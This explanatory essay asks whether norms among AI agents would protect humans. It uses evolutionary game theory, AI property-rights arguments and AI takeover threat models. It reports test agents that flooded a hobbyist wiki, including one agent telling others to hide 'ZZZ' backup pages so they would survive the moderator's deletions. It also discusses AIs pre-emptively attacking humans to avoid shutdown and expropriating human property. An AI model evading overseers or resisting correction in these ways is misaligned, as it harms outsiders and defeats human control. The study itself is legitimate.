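# Whether norms that emerge among AI agents would protect outsiders

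## What conventions are, and who counts as an outsider

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions over many steps. It has two parts, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*: the model and a "harness", the surrounding code that writes the model's prompts, calls outside tools and keeps the model reasoning and acting without a person at each step. When many agents deal with one another, they can settle into shared practices that nobody designed. Evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists and economists use to study how behavior spreads through a population, gives some predictions about which practices will last. Whether those practices would also protect people who have no part in forming them is disputed.

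In one well-documented case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing made about fifteen thousand edits to a few small German-language wikis between 24 May and 22 June 2026. Most of the edits were to DseWiki, a 25-year-old hobbyists' site for software developers. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions using figures from public statistics websites, and different agents got the same questions at different times. Although nobody had asked them to cooperate, agents that were further along would write the questions and their answers on the wiki so that agents behind them could prepare. Each agent lasted about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, so one batch could pass information to the next only through the wiki's pages.

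The agents soon wrote alike. They signed with names built from the same few pieces (Open, AI, Agent, Research, Helper), and they used two rival labels, "R4" and "#4", for the fourth round of a test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) took 17 such pairs of rival forms and compared each agent's first choice with the forms already on the page it was writing on. The chance of using a form rose almost in proportion to its share of that page. For labels coined on the wiki, agents almost always copied what they saw. An agent that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" about 5% of the time. Which label won depended on who had written first, not on anything about the labels themselves. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) found in the same archive that the agents' formats for coordinating converged within a day.

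The agents overwhelmed the people who kept the wiki. A moderator deleted pages by hand every evening, at most about 100 a day, while some 400 new ones came in, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*. The agents created roughly 4,600 pages, compared with the 2,640 that DseWiki's human writers had built up since 2001. Lütje counted about 2.66 million requests for content and 1.58 million searches in four months of server logs, though some of these may have come from other visitors. One agent noticed that pages were being deleted in alphabetical order and told the others that if its page vanished, they should look for a backup whose name began with "ZZZ", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. On 4 September the wiki's operator ended open editing, and anyone who wants to write there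 now has to ask for a password.

### Games, conventions and norms

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant, called a player, gets a result that depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does, whether in money, test points, offspring or anything else a player can have more or less of. An equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own behavior.

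The wiki labels are a small example. Suppose a note is useful only if the next agent can read it, so two agents get 1 point each when they use the same label and 0 when they use different ones. If both write "R4", neither gains by switching alone, so that is an equilibrium. Both writing "#4" is an equally good equilibrium.

A convention is a pattern of behavior that each member of a population does best to follow as long as most others do. It needs no enforcement, since anyone who departs from it alone ends up worse off. It doesn't have to be the best arrangement available, or even a good one. A population can be stuck with a convention that every member would like to replace, because switching benefits each member only if most others switch at the same time.

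A norm is a convention backed by approval, blame or punishment. The wiki agents' notation would have become a norm if they had begun to ignore or delete notes with the wrong label. Experimenters have seen the beginnings of norms among language models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) cites work in which agents came to punish others for not punishing defectors, the players who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. An act that benefits an agent may stop doing so once its peers punish it, so a norm can sustain behavior that a convention alone could not.

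### How conduct spreads

The concept of equilibrium explains which patterns can last once they are in place, but not how a population reaches them. In the early 1970s, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price took up a version of this problem for fights between animals, which do not reason about their best reply. In their account, strategies spread because they succeed, whereas in ordinary game theory players choose them by reasoning.

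Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each follows one kind of conduct, such as writing "R4" or writing "#4". After each round of play, conduct gains followers if its payoff was above average and loses them if it was below. Among animals this happens through offspring, and among people largely through imitation. Among AI agents it could happen when a company keeps the agent that made money and switches off the one that lost it, when a developer trains the next model on the runs that scored best, or when one agent reads about another's success and does the same. The population then plays again, and the payoffs change because the mix of conduct among partners has changed.

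The standard way to write this down is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that follows conduct i, πᵢ is the average payoff of those who follow it, and π̄ is the average payoff of everyone. The left side is the rate at which xᵢ changes. The share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far the conduct's average payoff exceeds the population's, and it shrinks when that payoff is below the population's average.

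If 70% of agents in the label example write "R4", an agent that writes "R4" meets another that does so 70% of the time and earns 0.7 on average. An agent that writes "#4" earns 0.3. The population's average is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so agents that write "R4" earn 0.12 more than average, and their share grows at a rate of 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084. As their share grows, they earn still more, and eventually everyone writes "R4". If "#4" had started with 70%, everyone would have ended up writing "#4".

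The equation assumes that agents copy what succeeds, which probably did not hold on the wiki. De Marzo and colleagues found that, among pages that had drawn similar numbers of agents, a page with ten lines in the list of recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract the next agent as a page with one. Among pages equally visible in that list, those that had already drawn fifty agents did hardly better than those that had drawn a few. Their models reproduce the main patterns in the archive but do not include quality, usefulness or goals. Lütje looked at 510 groups of agents that faced the same questions at about the same time and left some trace of their progress. He found no robust sign that groups that coordinated more got further, though the traces are patchy and do not show whether the answers were right. The wiki is therefore good evidence that agents can arrive at shared practices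 without design, but weak evidence about selection by payoff. In the equation, copying of this sort corresponds to the case in which every form has the same payoff, so the bracket is zero and the shares change only by chance.

Evolutionary predictions are more plausible where someone measures how well the agents perform and acts on the results, as a firm does with software that sets its prices or places its bids.

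### Insiders and outsiders

An insider is an agent whose successes and failures affect which conduct spreads in the population. An outsider is anyone who is affected by the insiders' conduct but whose own gains and losses have no effect on which conduct spreads. Economists would call the insiders' effects on outsiders externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on someone who is not party to the interaction.

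The moderator of DseWiki came close to this. The moderator lost evenings, but this didn't lower any agent's test result. The moderator could change what later agents saw and copied only by deleting pages, and this worked too slowly. Agents typically wrote on a page for about an hour, while the typical page stayed up for about fifteen days. When the agents stopped on 22 June, only 292 of 4,024 pages had been deleted and not restored. Closing the wiki to open editing did take the medium away, but that happened more than two months after the episode ended.

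The same person can therefore be an outsider in one setting and not in another. Suppose a woman buys a lamp online from one of several shops that use software to set their prices. If a shop's price is too high, she can buy elsewhere, which reduces the shop's earnings and gives its owner a reason to replace the software. This effect may be weak. Even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, as Quanta Magazine reported in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), and if every shop's price has gone up, switching shops does her little good. Still, her spending helps determine which pricing software the shops keep.

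Now suppose she also keeps her programming projects on a small code-hosting site. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions that crawlers collecting text to train language models have accidentally knocked some such sites offline because so many were downloading at once. In this setting she is an outsider. If her site goes down, she cannot reach her own work that day, but a crawler that already has its copy loses nothing, and whoever runs it sees a successful download.

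Whether someone is an outsider depends on whether their losses affect which conventions spread, so humans are not automatically outsiders, and an AI agent can be an outsider to the dealings of other AI agents. This status can also change. If the woman complains, and the company behind the crawler pays a fine or retrains its system as a result, her loss has begun to affect which conventions spread. Much of the disagreement about AI norms is about whether this kind of feedback will exist and how strong it will be.

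### Two agents and a bystander

A small game captures the problem. Two agents work together on a job, such as collecting data from someone's website, and each can act carefully or carelessly. A careful agent spaces out its requests and checks the results, but this effort is wasted unless its partner does the same. A careless agent gets a modest return whatever its partner does. The outsider is the website's owner.

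| First agent | Second agent | First agent earns | Second agent earns | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Careful | Careless | 0 | 3 | left open |
| Careless | Careful | 3 | 0 | left open |
| Careless | Careless | 3 | 3 | −10 |

(The outsider's payoff in a mixed pair can stay open, because such pairs are rare once a convention is in place.)

This game has two conventions: either all agents are careful or all are careless. Each lasts because an agent that departs from it alone does worse. An agent that turns careless when the others are careful gets 3 instead of 4, and one that turns careful when the others are careless gets 0 instead of 3.

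The replicator equation gives the same result and shows what happens in between. Let p be the share of careful agents. A careful agent meets another careful one with probability p and so earns 4p on average; a careless agent always earns 3. The equation then becomes

dp/dt = p (1 − p) (4p − 3)

When 90% of agents are careful, being careful earns 3.6 and the alternative earns 3, so the careful share grows. When 50% are careful, being careful earns only 2 and the alternative still earns 3, so the careful share shrinks. At exactly 75%, both earn the same and the share stays constant, but this balance is not a convention, because one more or one fewer careful agent would tip the population towards everyone being careful or no one being careful.

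Both the agents and the website's owner are better off when everyone is careful. Counting all three parties, a careful pair produces a total of 8 and a careless pair a total of −4. But the outsider's loss of 10 does not appear in the equation, so every share would change in exactly the same way if the loss were 1,000, or if it were a gain. The higher payoff from care also does not settle which of the two conventions a population is likely to end up in.

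### Three views

One view is that the norms AI agents develop among themselves would cover humans too, because an agent that is careless with people gives its peers reason to distrust it. A second view is that these norms would leave humans out, because norms develop to serve those whose payoffs shape them, and humans would increasingly not be in that group. A third view is that training and institutions determine whether the norms cover humans. *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that a model's training and instructions determine what it treats as being at stake, so nobody can work out the norms of a population of such agents from a table of payoffs.

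The three views part on five points:

1. which convention a population reaches when it could settle on more than one, and whether harm to outsiders has any influence on that;
2. whether an agent that harms an outsider loses standing, the reputation among its peers on which their willingness to deal with it depends;
3. whether cooperation inside a group brings neglect of those outside it, or worse;
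4. what happens when insiders profit from outsiders' losses, unlike the agents in the game above, who do better when the outsider is safe;
5. whether humans can keep a say in which norms win.

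## The view that rules kept among AIs would also protect humans

AI agents that own things, trade and make promises to one another will need rules about theft and broken promises. On one view, those rules would also protect humans, even if the AIs didn't care about humans. The economist Robin Hanson argued for this view in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), after a workshop where two dozen specialists had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought the law robots lived under mattered more.

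Hanson thinks humans should judge future AIs as they would judge a country they had to move to. People choosing a new country would care far more about whether they could earn a living there, whether the things they like were cheap, and whether they would be safe from thieves and murderers than about what its people say they value in surveys. Retirees would care less about work but just as much about safety. While AIs are not vastly more capable than people, humans should want them to be skilled and law-abiding, because such AIs make good trading partners. Once AIs are far ahead, humans will be like retirees, with little work to sell and a need for neighbors who respect their savings. Hanson wrote that humans can prosper then if the AIs "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans, because the economy would be so rich that even modest savings would buy a comfortable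 life.

Hanson's commenters asked why AIs would keep to such a law once they could safely break it. He replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, partly by quoting an essay he had written in 1994. He argued that short people could in principle band together tonight and kill all the tall people, and that one reason they don't is that "all the blond people might go next week". Organizing a majority against a minority is hard the first time and easier afterwards, so everyone who joins the first attack has more reason to fear a second. A minority with many ties to the rest of society is also a harder target, since its members hear of the plan early, have friends who object, and can propose other victims. As long as robots had such ties to humans and gained power gradually and lawfully, Hanson saw no more reason for them to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate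 retirees. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he applied the same reasoning to retirement contracts, arguing that later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of unraveling the contract law on which everything else depends.

Some of what protects retirees may be peculiar to humans. Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, names compassion and perhaps conformity, which AIs might lack. Two other protections should work among agents of any kind. Whoever proposes robbing a minority risks punishment from the majority that still backs the law, and each successful robbery makes the next one easier to organize, so the robbers could themselves become victims. But if an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else, Grace notes, the robbers can expect the robberies to stop there. Humans would therefore be safer among many different kinds of AI and human–AI mixtures,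 and less safe if the law treated humans and AIs as separate groups from the start.

### Property as a focal point

Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, he uses this reasoning to argue that AIs should be able to earn wages and own property. An AI without rights, he writes, "has nothing to lose but its chains", while an AI with savings has something to lose if property stops being safe.

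The argument relies on a focal point, an outcome people settle on without discussion because it stands out to all of them. Everyone gains from agreeing on who owns what, and the obvious agreement is that people keep what they already have. Assadi's example is Alaska, where property that doesn't belong to the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but more because people everywhere else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing. AIs that considered robbing humans would have the same worry.

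Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism. From 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and took steps towards abolishing money. In a 2026 interview with Daniel Filan on episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St. Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation doesn't explain all of this. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, so their failure is weak evidence about what would happen if AIs robbed a group that no longer did any of the work.

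Assadi argues more persuasively that respect for property does not depend on human feelings. Many hunter-gatherers expected a successful hunter to hand over his kill, and they ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered hunters who refused. Strong property rights came with large, complex economies, which suggests that these rights solve a problem any such economy has. Even an AI whose only goal was to acquire paperclips could work, invest and spend its earnings on them.

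If this is right, humans could be safe even as complete outsiders whose losses do not directly harm AIs, because robbing humans would change what AIs expect from one another.

### Other lines the AIs could draw

The present system of property is only one possible focal point. Assadi considers three others.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single superintelligent AI owns everything, because it would have no peers to alarm. He thinks this is unlikely, because it would probably take a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an ever faster rate. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, whether an explosion happens depends on whether r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles, is above 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1. But recent progress also drew on growing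 supplies of chips and data, whereas during an explosion the stock of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce all their own data. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%, a personal judgment based on very noisy estimates. Without an explosion, he expects AIs to be better than humans at some tasks and worse at others for long enough to become part of the human economy and its law.

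AIs might instead grant property rights only to agents with superhuman skill at coordination. If they could coordinate perfectly, they could rob humans and trust one another not to rob fellow AIs. Assadi answers that even fully rational agents often fail to reach agreements, because they hide information from one another and cannot commit their future selves. Sharing their code would not solve this, since neural networks are too opaque for anyone to predict their behavior by reading them. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce a treaty between them, but either might hide a back door in it.

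Well-organized parties also don't usually rob badly organized ones under a shared legal system. Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his property. Assadi says the worst cases came when groups met without any common law, as when Europeans reached Tasmania and destroyed a people who had no authorities to negotiate with. The ice cream example is less reassuring than it looks, however, because the seller has a government above both himself and Amazon, while humans in a world run by AIs might have no one to appeal to except other AIs.

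The third alternative is that AIs respect only one another's property. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises this possibility against arguments like Assadi's. Assadi asks why AIs would divide the world into AIs and humans when they could form alliances that included humans or fight among themselves. He argues that most differences between groups never lead to war, and that wars of extermination have usually come from irrational ideology or from threats that one side carried out to stay credible. He worries more about slavery. After the slave revolution in Haiti, for example, the new ruler ordered the killing of all the French there in 1804. A law that makes every AI someone's property draws the kind of line between humans and AIs that Grace warned against, which is one of Assadi's reasons for giving AIs rights.

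### Repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar proposal through a different argument. They start from present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and an AI capable of resisting has reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can either attack the other, by trying to disable it permanently, or ignore it and pursue its own goals.

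| Humans | AIs | Humans' payoff | AIs' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack | Ignore | 5,000 | 0 |
| Ignore | Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | Ignore | 3,000 | 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, yet both would be better off if neither attacked. Attacking earns 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side also attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side ignores it. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

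Small bargains are easier to enforce. Suppose an AI agrees to invent a vaccine in return for computing time. If either side cheats, the courts still exist and can make it pay damages. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them. Courts matter because, as Salib told Filan in episode 44 in 2025, reputation without law supports trade mainly in small, close communities. In the model, each honored bargain earns both sides 3 and can be followed by another. An attack earns at most 5,000 and ends the game, so trade earns each side more than an attack could after 1,667 bargains, when the total reaches 5,001.

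That sum gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just require more bargains, but with enough discounting, no number of bargains suffices. If each bargain is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one bargain a day, this requires discounting the future by less than about 20% a year. The condition is easy to meet with thousands of bargains a day.

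Trade does not remove the mutual-attack equilibrium either, because a player who expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Like the game between careful and careless agents, the new game has a good convention and a bad one. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights before they are dangerous would lead both sides to expect trade.

Their argument also depends on humans having something to sell. By comparative advantage, an AI that is better than humans at everything may still hire them for some jobs, to free itself for more valuable work. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips. It gains by paying humans to look after its servers, because this leaves more of its chips for mathematics. If it were short of energy instead, humans would be using up what it lacked, and it would do better to let them starve. An AI that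 could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself, and had nothing to gain from trade, would have no reason to respect the arrangement.

In Assadi's account, humans can live entirely off what they own, so he does not assume that AIs will want human labor. He also expects property rights to change what AIs want, whereas Salib and Goldstein take AIs' goals as given. If a company could no longer keep whatever its AI earned, it would have to train AIs that wanted to pay it back. Filan objected that a company able to do this could align its AIs in other ways too, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi replied that later AIs may drift from the aims of the first ones, and that humans would then need the protection of property.

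### How much fear is enough

If humans have nothing to sell, the fear of being next has to do most of the work. A simple inequality shows how strong it must be. Let W be what an AI owns, G its share of the loot if the AIs rob humans, and p the amount by which the robbery raises its chance of later losing its own holdings. Leaving other costs aside, the AI is better off without the robbery if

pW > G

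Suppose there are 100 AIs with 1 unit each, and humans own 10 units. If the AIs take the humans' wealth and split it equally, each gains 0.1 units, so p must exceed 10% for restraint to be the better choice. If humans own 90 units, each AI gains 0.9, and p must exceed 90%. These thresholds assume that an AI that is robbed later loses only what it had before. If it would also lose its share of the loot, the thresholds fall to about 9% and 47%, which are the fractions of all wealth that humans hold in the two cases.

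On either version, humans are safest when they own little compared with the AIs. This fits the distant future Hanson and Assadi describe, in which humans live modestly off old savings. Humans would have much less protection in a period when AIs can already take their property and they still own about half of everything.

Other losses make restraint more attractive. A war destroys goods, and frightened AIs may work and invest less. If each AI lost 0.3 units this way in the second example, p would need to exceed only 60%. Delay makes restraint less attractive, since an AI may care little about a loss decades away. Because p measures only the added risk, an AI that expects to lose its property anyway has less to fear from setting a bad example.

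A harder problem is that a single AI may not get to choose between the two worlds the inequality compares, one where AIs rob humans and one where they don't. If the other 99 are going to rob humans anyway, an AI that refuses faces the same danger later and gets no loot. Respect for human property is therefore a convention that AIs may have to maintain by punishing robbers, so Assadi suggested to Filan that AIs might police one another. Filan worried about a chain reaction, in which each AI has perhaps a 0.5% chance of trying to expropriate something and one success weakens everyone else's reasons for restraint. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 39%. Assadi agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

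### Drawing the line at usefulness

Filan's main objection was that AIs could rob humans without much risk to themselves by taking property only from those who do no useful work. He imagined a world around 2100 in which AIs do everything that matters, so letting humans keep their property would no longer encourage anyone to produce anything. Assadi had described three grades of AI and said the weakest would see the humans' fate as a warning. Filan replied that the weakest AIs would still be doing useful work, so a rule allowing AIs to take property only from those who do none wouldn't affect them.

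Assadi answered that the A AIs would not stay useful forever. As AI improves, they will probably become obsolete while still owning what they have earned, which will put them in the same position as the humans. A rule that those who do not work shall not eat would then harm them too. Assadi also asked why, if upgrades could keep AIs useful forever, humans couldn't have upgrades too. Filan guessed that AIs would be easier to upgrade, since their makers could design them for it. If progress eventually stopped, the last generation of AIs might have no successor to fear, though Assadi thought that changing fashions and business practices could make even that generation obsolete. Filan found it plausible that AI would keep improving long enough for the argument to apply.

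Assadi said that an AI sure of staying dominant might still hold back, because weaker AIs could strike or demand higher wages. Filan imagined top AIs doing 60% of the work and weaker ones 40%. The top AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option human conquerors never had. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that an economy might always need small, cheap models for simple jobs. They agreed that nobody knows how hard it will be to protect the computers.

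Filan also asked why the argument does not already stop humans from killing pigs, since something stronger may one day have power over humans too. Assadi replied that animals don't follow a rule against killing each other. He added that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them, while AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs may follow. He then wondered whether the argument meant he should become a vegetarian again. Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk eat meat, which suggests that even people who understand this reasoning often don't act on it.

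### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on there being many AIs with different levels of ability, so that robbing humans would alarm other AIs whose reaction matters. It also assumes gradual change, so that AIs build up property under human law before they can do without humans. The AIs must coordinate well enough to maintain a legal system, but not so well that they can agree to rob humans once and then stop. They also must not hate humans. Assadi grants that property rights would be little help against AIs that saw humans as President Andrew Jackson saw American Indians. He told Filan that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be about 5–10% with property rights for AIs, and perhaps twice that without them. He thinks much of the remaining risk comes from one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, pulling rapidly ahead of everyone else.

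Even if all these assumptions hold, the argument is mainly about total expropriation. Assadi thinks Thomas Jefferson's policy towards American Indians made economic sense for the United States, though he does not call it just. The policy combined help with modern farming and half-forced sales of most of their land. AIs might take a lot from humans in the same way without making other owners feel unsafe. They might also do harm without taking anything. DseWiki was open for anyone to edit, so agents could take up many of its moderator's evenings without stealing anything.

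## The view that AI norms would leave humans out

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined creatures who live among humans and can reason, but who are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist or make humans "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought "the laws of humanity" would require humans to treat these creatures gently, but humans would owe them no duties of justice. The creatures could own nothing in their own right, so they would have to give up whatever humans wanted and could keep the rest only with humans' permission.

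This follows from Hume's view of what justice is for. By justice he mainly means rules about property and promises, which he thinks bind people only because keeping them is useful. In a golden age when rivers run with wine and milk, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, a survivor may take whatever will save him, regardless of who owns it. Rules against robbing the weak creatures would likewise be useless to the strong, who lose nothing by taking what they like.

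His argument has four steps:

1. Rules of justice are conventions, which people keep because each of them gains when the others keep them too.
2. The strong gain from keeping these rules with a weaker group only if that group can help them by cooperating or hurt them by resisting.
3. A group that is far enough below the others in power can do neither.
4. The strong therefore have no reason of their own to extend the rules to that group.

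In the AI version of this argument, AIs take the place of Hume's humans and humans take the place of the creatures. Hanson and Assadi would reject step 2, because they think an AI that robs humans alarms other AIs.

Step 3 is also demanding, since Hume's creatures are incapable of *all* resistance. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi pointed out that insurgents often inflict heavy losses on a much stronger enemy, even if that enemy wins. Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' equipment is, the more damage humans could do by breaking it, unless the AIs were also much better at guarding it.

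### What Hume's argument leaves open

Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. Europeans, he wrote, had imagined themselves as far above American Indians as above animals, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He added that men in many nations denied women all property, although he believed women could usually break up the men's "confederacy" by winning over individual men.

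Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argued that Hume was really thinking about women. His earlier *Treatise* had not made equality of power a condition of justice, but it had a chapter on the special duties of chastity that convention imposed on women, which raised the question of whether women had any part in making the conventions that bound them. Outsiders can be worse off than simply unprotected, because insiders may also expect them to obey the norms.

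Baier also thought Hume's conclusion was too strong. Children do not make the law, yet adults can agree on laws that give children rights. On her most charitable reading, Hume means only that the weak cannot depend on conventions that serve the strong, because those conventions might or might not cover them.

Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who works on game theory, has tried to show how norms could protect people who can never contribute. Sugden (2021), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, explains that Vanderschraaf adds such people to a game in which the other players help one another. Suppose a group has ten members who can help and two who can't, and each of the twelve needs help once a year. An able member gives up 1 unit of welfare to help each of the other eleven and gains 20 units when they help her. If the convention is to help everybody,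 she therefore gives up 11 units a year and gains 20. If she refuses to help the two, and the others stop helping her because of it, she saves at most 11 units a year and loses 20. The convention can therefore last, even though the two give nothing back.

However, a convention of helping only the ten can also last, and it leaves each able member with 11 a year instead of 9. Vanderschraaf's account allows rules that protect the vulnerable but, as Sugden notes, does not require them. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the complaint that conventions of mutual advantage can never protect the vulnerable from the complaint that they don't guarantee protection. The example refutes the first complaint, since one working case of protection is enough, but not the second.

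*Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) argues that what Hume called humanity gives the weak poor protection if justice fails them. In Hume's account, people can feel for anyone but mostly act for those close to them, so humanity "feels extensive, but acts narrow". It also gives way when the interests of the weak conflict with those of the strong. Even when the strong do act on it, they decide what counts as help. Zagorac takes an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which a spaceship's crew finds people on a dying planet who refuse to leave. The crew moves them by force, believing this is for their own good. Humans could rely on this protection only if AIs were kind, and even kind AIs could override their wishes in the same way.

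### The hen and the city of mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, apply similar reasoning to AIs on their website If Anyone Builds It. They doubt that there will be a society of AIs, since one AI might defeat its rivals, or several might merge or build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. In their view, even if there are many AIs, two of them can agree to leave each other's things alone unless they negotiate a trade. If humans threaten neither AI, the two don't need to add that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans.

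Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could rob humans without looking like a thief to other AIs. They compare it to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees him concludes that he will steal from his neighbors. Similarly, an AI could reliably keep its word to other AIs while breaking it to humans.

The comparison works partly because the neighbors know they will never be hens. But Assadi's AIs expect to become obsolete, so they might see their own future in what happens to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds and check directly whether a peer is honest. If that proved hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to check. An AI that could confirm that its peers would respect its property even after it became obsolete would not need to worry about what they had done to humans.

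Humans could not join such arrangements. If an AI offered to build, with humans, a trusted third AI to enforce a deal, the humans probably could not design it themselves or tell an honest design from a rigged one. Assadi doubts that inspection will work this well, and he limits his conclusion to AIs that still predict one another's behavior from past behavior. The disagreement between the two sides therefore depends in part on how well AIs can verify one another, which is partly a technical question.

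Yudkowsky and Soares also think human ownership would be unstable. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice also make all the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the humans would end up with nearly all the real power.

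Baier's example of children shows that weakness alone doesn't lead to this result. A child can inherit a house she could never defend, and trustees will look after it until she grows up. But other adults enforce the trustees' duties, many of them love children, and all of them were children once. The mice have no such backing, and the prediction about the city assumes that nobody powerful gains from protecting the mice's property. Hanson and Assadi dispute the corresponding claim about AIs.

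### Do animals show what would happen?

Human societies protect animals mainly where this suits human values and tastes, and people did not respect dodos' property. Assadi replies that humans can't bargain with most animals, whereas AIs can talk to humans, a point he takes from Katja Grace. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day and that people could hire them for perhaps $5 to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants would be even more useful inside pipes. People don't hire them because they can't tell ants what work they want done or what they would pay. Even one message, such as "go over there and we won't kill you", would benefit both sides.

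Filan was not convinced, saying that AIs might have forms of organization that humans could no more understand than ants can understand a company, and might find it too much work to explain even useful jobs to humans. Language gave humans a huge advantage in working together, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if no further advance of that size were possible. He suggested the ability to run an accurate simulation of someone else as one candidate. Assadi answered that humans might be able to take part in such an advance, and that some AIs might miss out and share the humans' worries.

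Filan also answered Assadi's point that animals don't follow a rule against killing each other. He said Assadi's argument about AIs depended only on the stronger group fearing for its own future, not on the weaker group behaving well. Assadi replied that the case for restraint would be much weaker if humans were killing AIs.

Hume's examples count against putting too much weight on communication. Women spoke the same language as men, lived under the same laws and did a large part of the work, yet many nations barred them from owning property. Being able to talk makes trade possible, but it doesn't force the stronger side to trade fairly, or to trade at all when it can take what it wants. Grace also acknowledges a limit to her argument, which is that at some point humans will be less useful to AIs than talking ants could be to humans. Before then, humans might keep some niche jobs for a while,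 even after AIs had become very powerful.

The comparison with animals can also be too pessimistic. People kill pigs because pork is unusually good food, but an AI would have no comparable use for human bodies. Assadi noted that most of the matter humans control is outside their bodies, so an AI would gain very little by killing people for their atoms. This argument offers less reassurance about people's land and power plants, which an AI could have a use for.

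### Exclusion without hostility

Humans could end up outside the rules even if no AI decides to rob anyone. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, made an early version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He imagined companies giving their AI agents slightly different instructions. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and some others, so it will tend to earn more. Other companies copy it or lose business. As this continues, agents that pursue their own ends with little regard for humans become more common, even if nobody wanted that.

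Hendrycks then asked whether the processes that produce cooperation in nature would help humans. Reciprocity, in which agents return favors or do them to earn a good reputation, could develop among AIs, but humans would be left out once they had little to offer in return. Kin selection favors helping relatives when r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the recipient's gain and c is the helper's loss. (Hendrycks states this inequality backwards, but the error does not affect the conclusion.) For an AI and a human, r is close to zero, while for copies of the same AI it could be close to one. Competition between groups favors cooperation within them, but AI-only groups would outcompete mixed groups unless the humans contributed something.

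The argument is weak where it moves from competition to disregard for humans. Selection favors whatever the selector rewards, which is why farmers have bred docile cattle. As long as human customers and courts reward safe agents and punish harmful ones, humans are insiders because they influence which agents succeed. But Hendrycks expected competition to push companies and governments into handing over more and more decisions to AIs, including decisions about the next generation of AIs, so that humans would gradually give up their power to select.

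*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this concern to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to keep running. The second reason may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labor. Most consumers can buy coffee because someone needs their work and pays them for it.

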